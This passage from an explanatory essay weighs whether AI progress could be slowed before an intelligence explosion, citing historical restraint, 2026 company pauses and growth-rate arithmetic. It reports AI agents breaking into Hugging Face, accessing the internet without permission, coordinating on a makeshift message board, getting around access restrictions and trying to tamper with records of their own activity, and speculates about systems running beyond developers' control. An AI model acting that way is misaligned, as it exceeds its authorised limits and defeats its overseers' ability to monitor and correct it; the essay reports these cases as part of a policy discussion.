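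Smith calls a delay of two to five years "small potatoes". He thinks that research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, would fall behind as soon as an explosion began. He may be right, but some preparations only need to be finished before the explosion starts. Chan and colleagues note that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so a few extra years could determine whether they are in place in time.

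### The record of restraint

Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists valuable technologies that people have apparently chosen not to pursue, which suggests that competition does not always defeat restraint. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although these infections kill about half a million people a year. The essay also lists human cloning, genetic modification of people, nuclear power and geoengineering.

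These cases show that people sometimes give up large benefits for decades, out of caution or distaste. They are weaker evidence that people can hold back permanently. The biologists resumed their experiments under safety rules within a few years, and the vaccine ban eventually ended. Many countries still restrict human cloning, but a country that cloned people would gain no obvious military advantage over its rivals.

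Weapons treaties are a closer but less encouraging comparison. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them. Countries that signed an agreement on AI would face the same temptation to cheat, though large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories.

AI companies showed some restraint in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its post *Path to Astra* says that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised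 limits in internal tests.

That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Of these proposals, coordinating the pace is the one that would slow AI down, and no company can do it alone. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

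OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest version of the competition argument, because a leading company delayed valuable work while its rivals continued. But OpenAI stopped because its systems had misbehaved, not because they were improving too fast, and it ended the August pauses within weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old pace over a period that included some of the same months. Voluntary pauses at one company are so far weak evidence that the industry could stop for long.

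### How speed affects the chance to stop

The faster intelligence grows, the less time people have to stop it. If each generation of machines in Chalmers's induction is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, reaching superintelligence takes 49 generations. If a generation lasts 25 years, people have more than a thousand years to see where the process is going, and they can refuse to build the next machine at any point. If a generation lasts a month, then in the two years a government might need to act, 24 generations would pass and the machines would become almost ten times as intelligent as people.

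Late action is even less effective if growth accelerates. In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, the first four doublings of software quality take about twelve and a half months, and the other five take less than five months. A law that took a year to pass would come into force near the end of the fourth doubling.

People might also lose the ability to stop the process as it went on. Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they will have fewer opportunities to find problems and less of the expertise needed to fix them. They also warn that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.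 More capable systems might keep running on computers that their developers don't control.

Some of the people behind the warning are building these systems themselves, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They regard an explosion as far from certain.

If growth is fast, the critical decision is whether to let AI take over the research. But companies automate their research gradually, so people may not recognise that decision when they make it. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that it could take many months to tell accelerating growth from steady growth. People who waited for clear evidence might act too late, but if they acted on forecasts, they would sometimes stop research that would never have caused an explosion. That would delay medical discoveries and other benefits. Stopping research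 would also require giving governments powers they could abuse. For example, Chan and colleagues mention that a government could slow down every company except its favourite.

If growth is slow, people can wait for better evidence and correct their mistakes, but they have to maintain any ban for much longer. A ban with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the annual risk stays the same, the ban will almost certainly fail eventually.

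However, the risk could change over time. If it halved every century as institutions improved, the ban would have about a 13 percent chance of lasting forever. So even if failure always remains possible, it isn't inevitable if the risk falls quickly enough. Cheaper computing, though, would raise the risk.

Speed also affects whether anyone could intervene after the first superhuman machine existed. Chalmers thinks that if this first machine greatly valued creating more intelligent successors, it may well make a singularity inevitable. If other superhuman machines already existed, they might be able to control a machine with that goal. In an avalanche, a machine with a head start of a few months could be many generations ahead before anyone built a rival. If each generation took 25 years, the same head start would give it almost no advantage.
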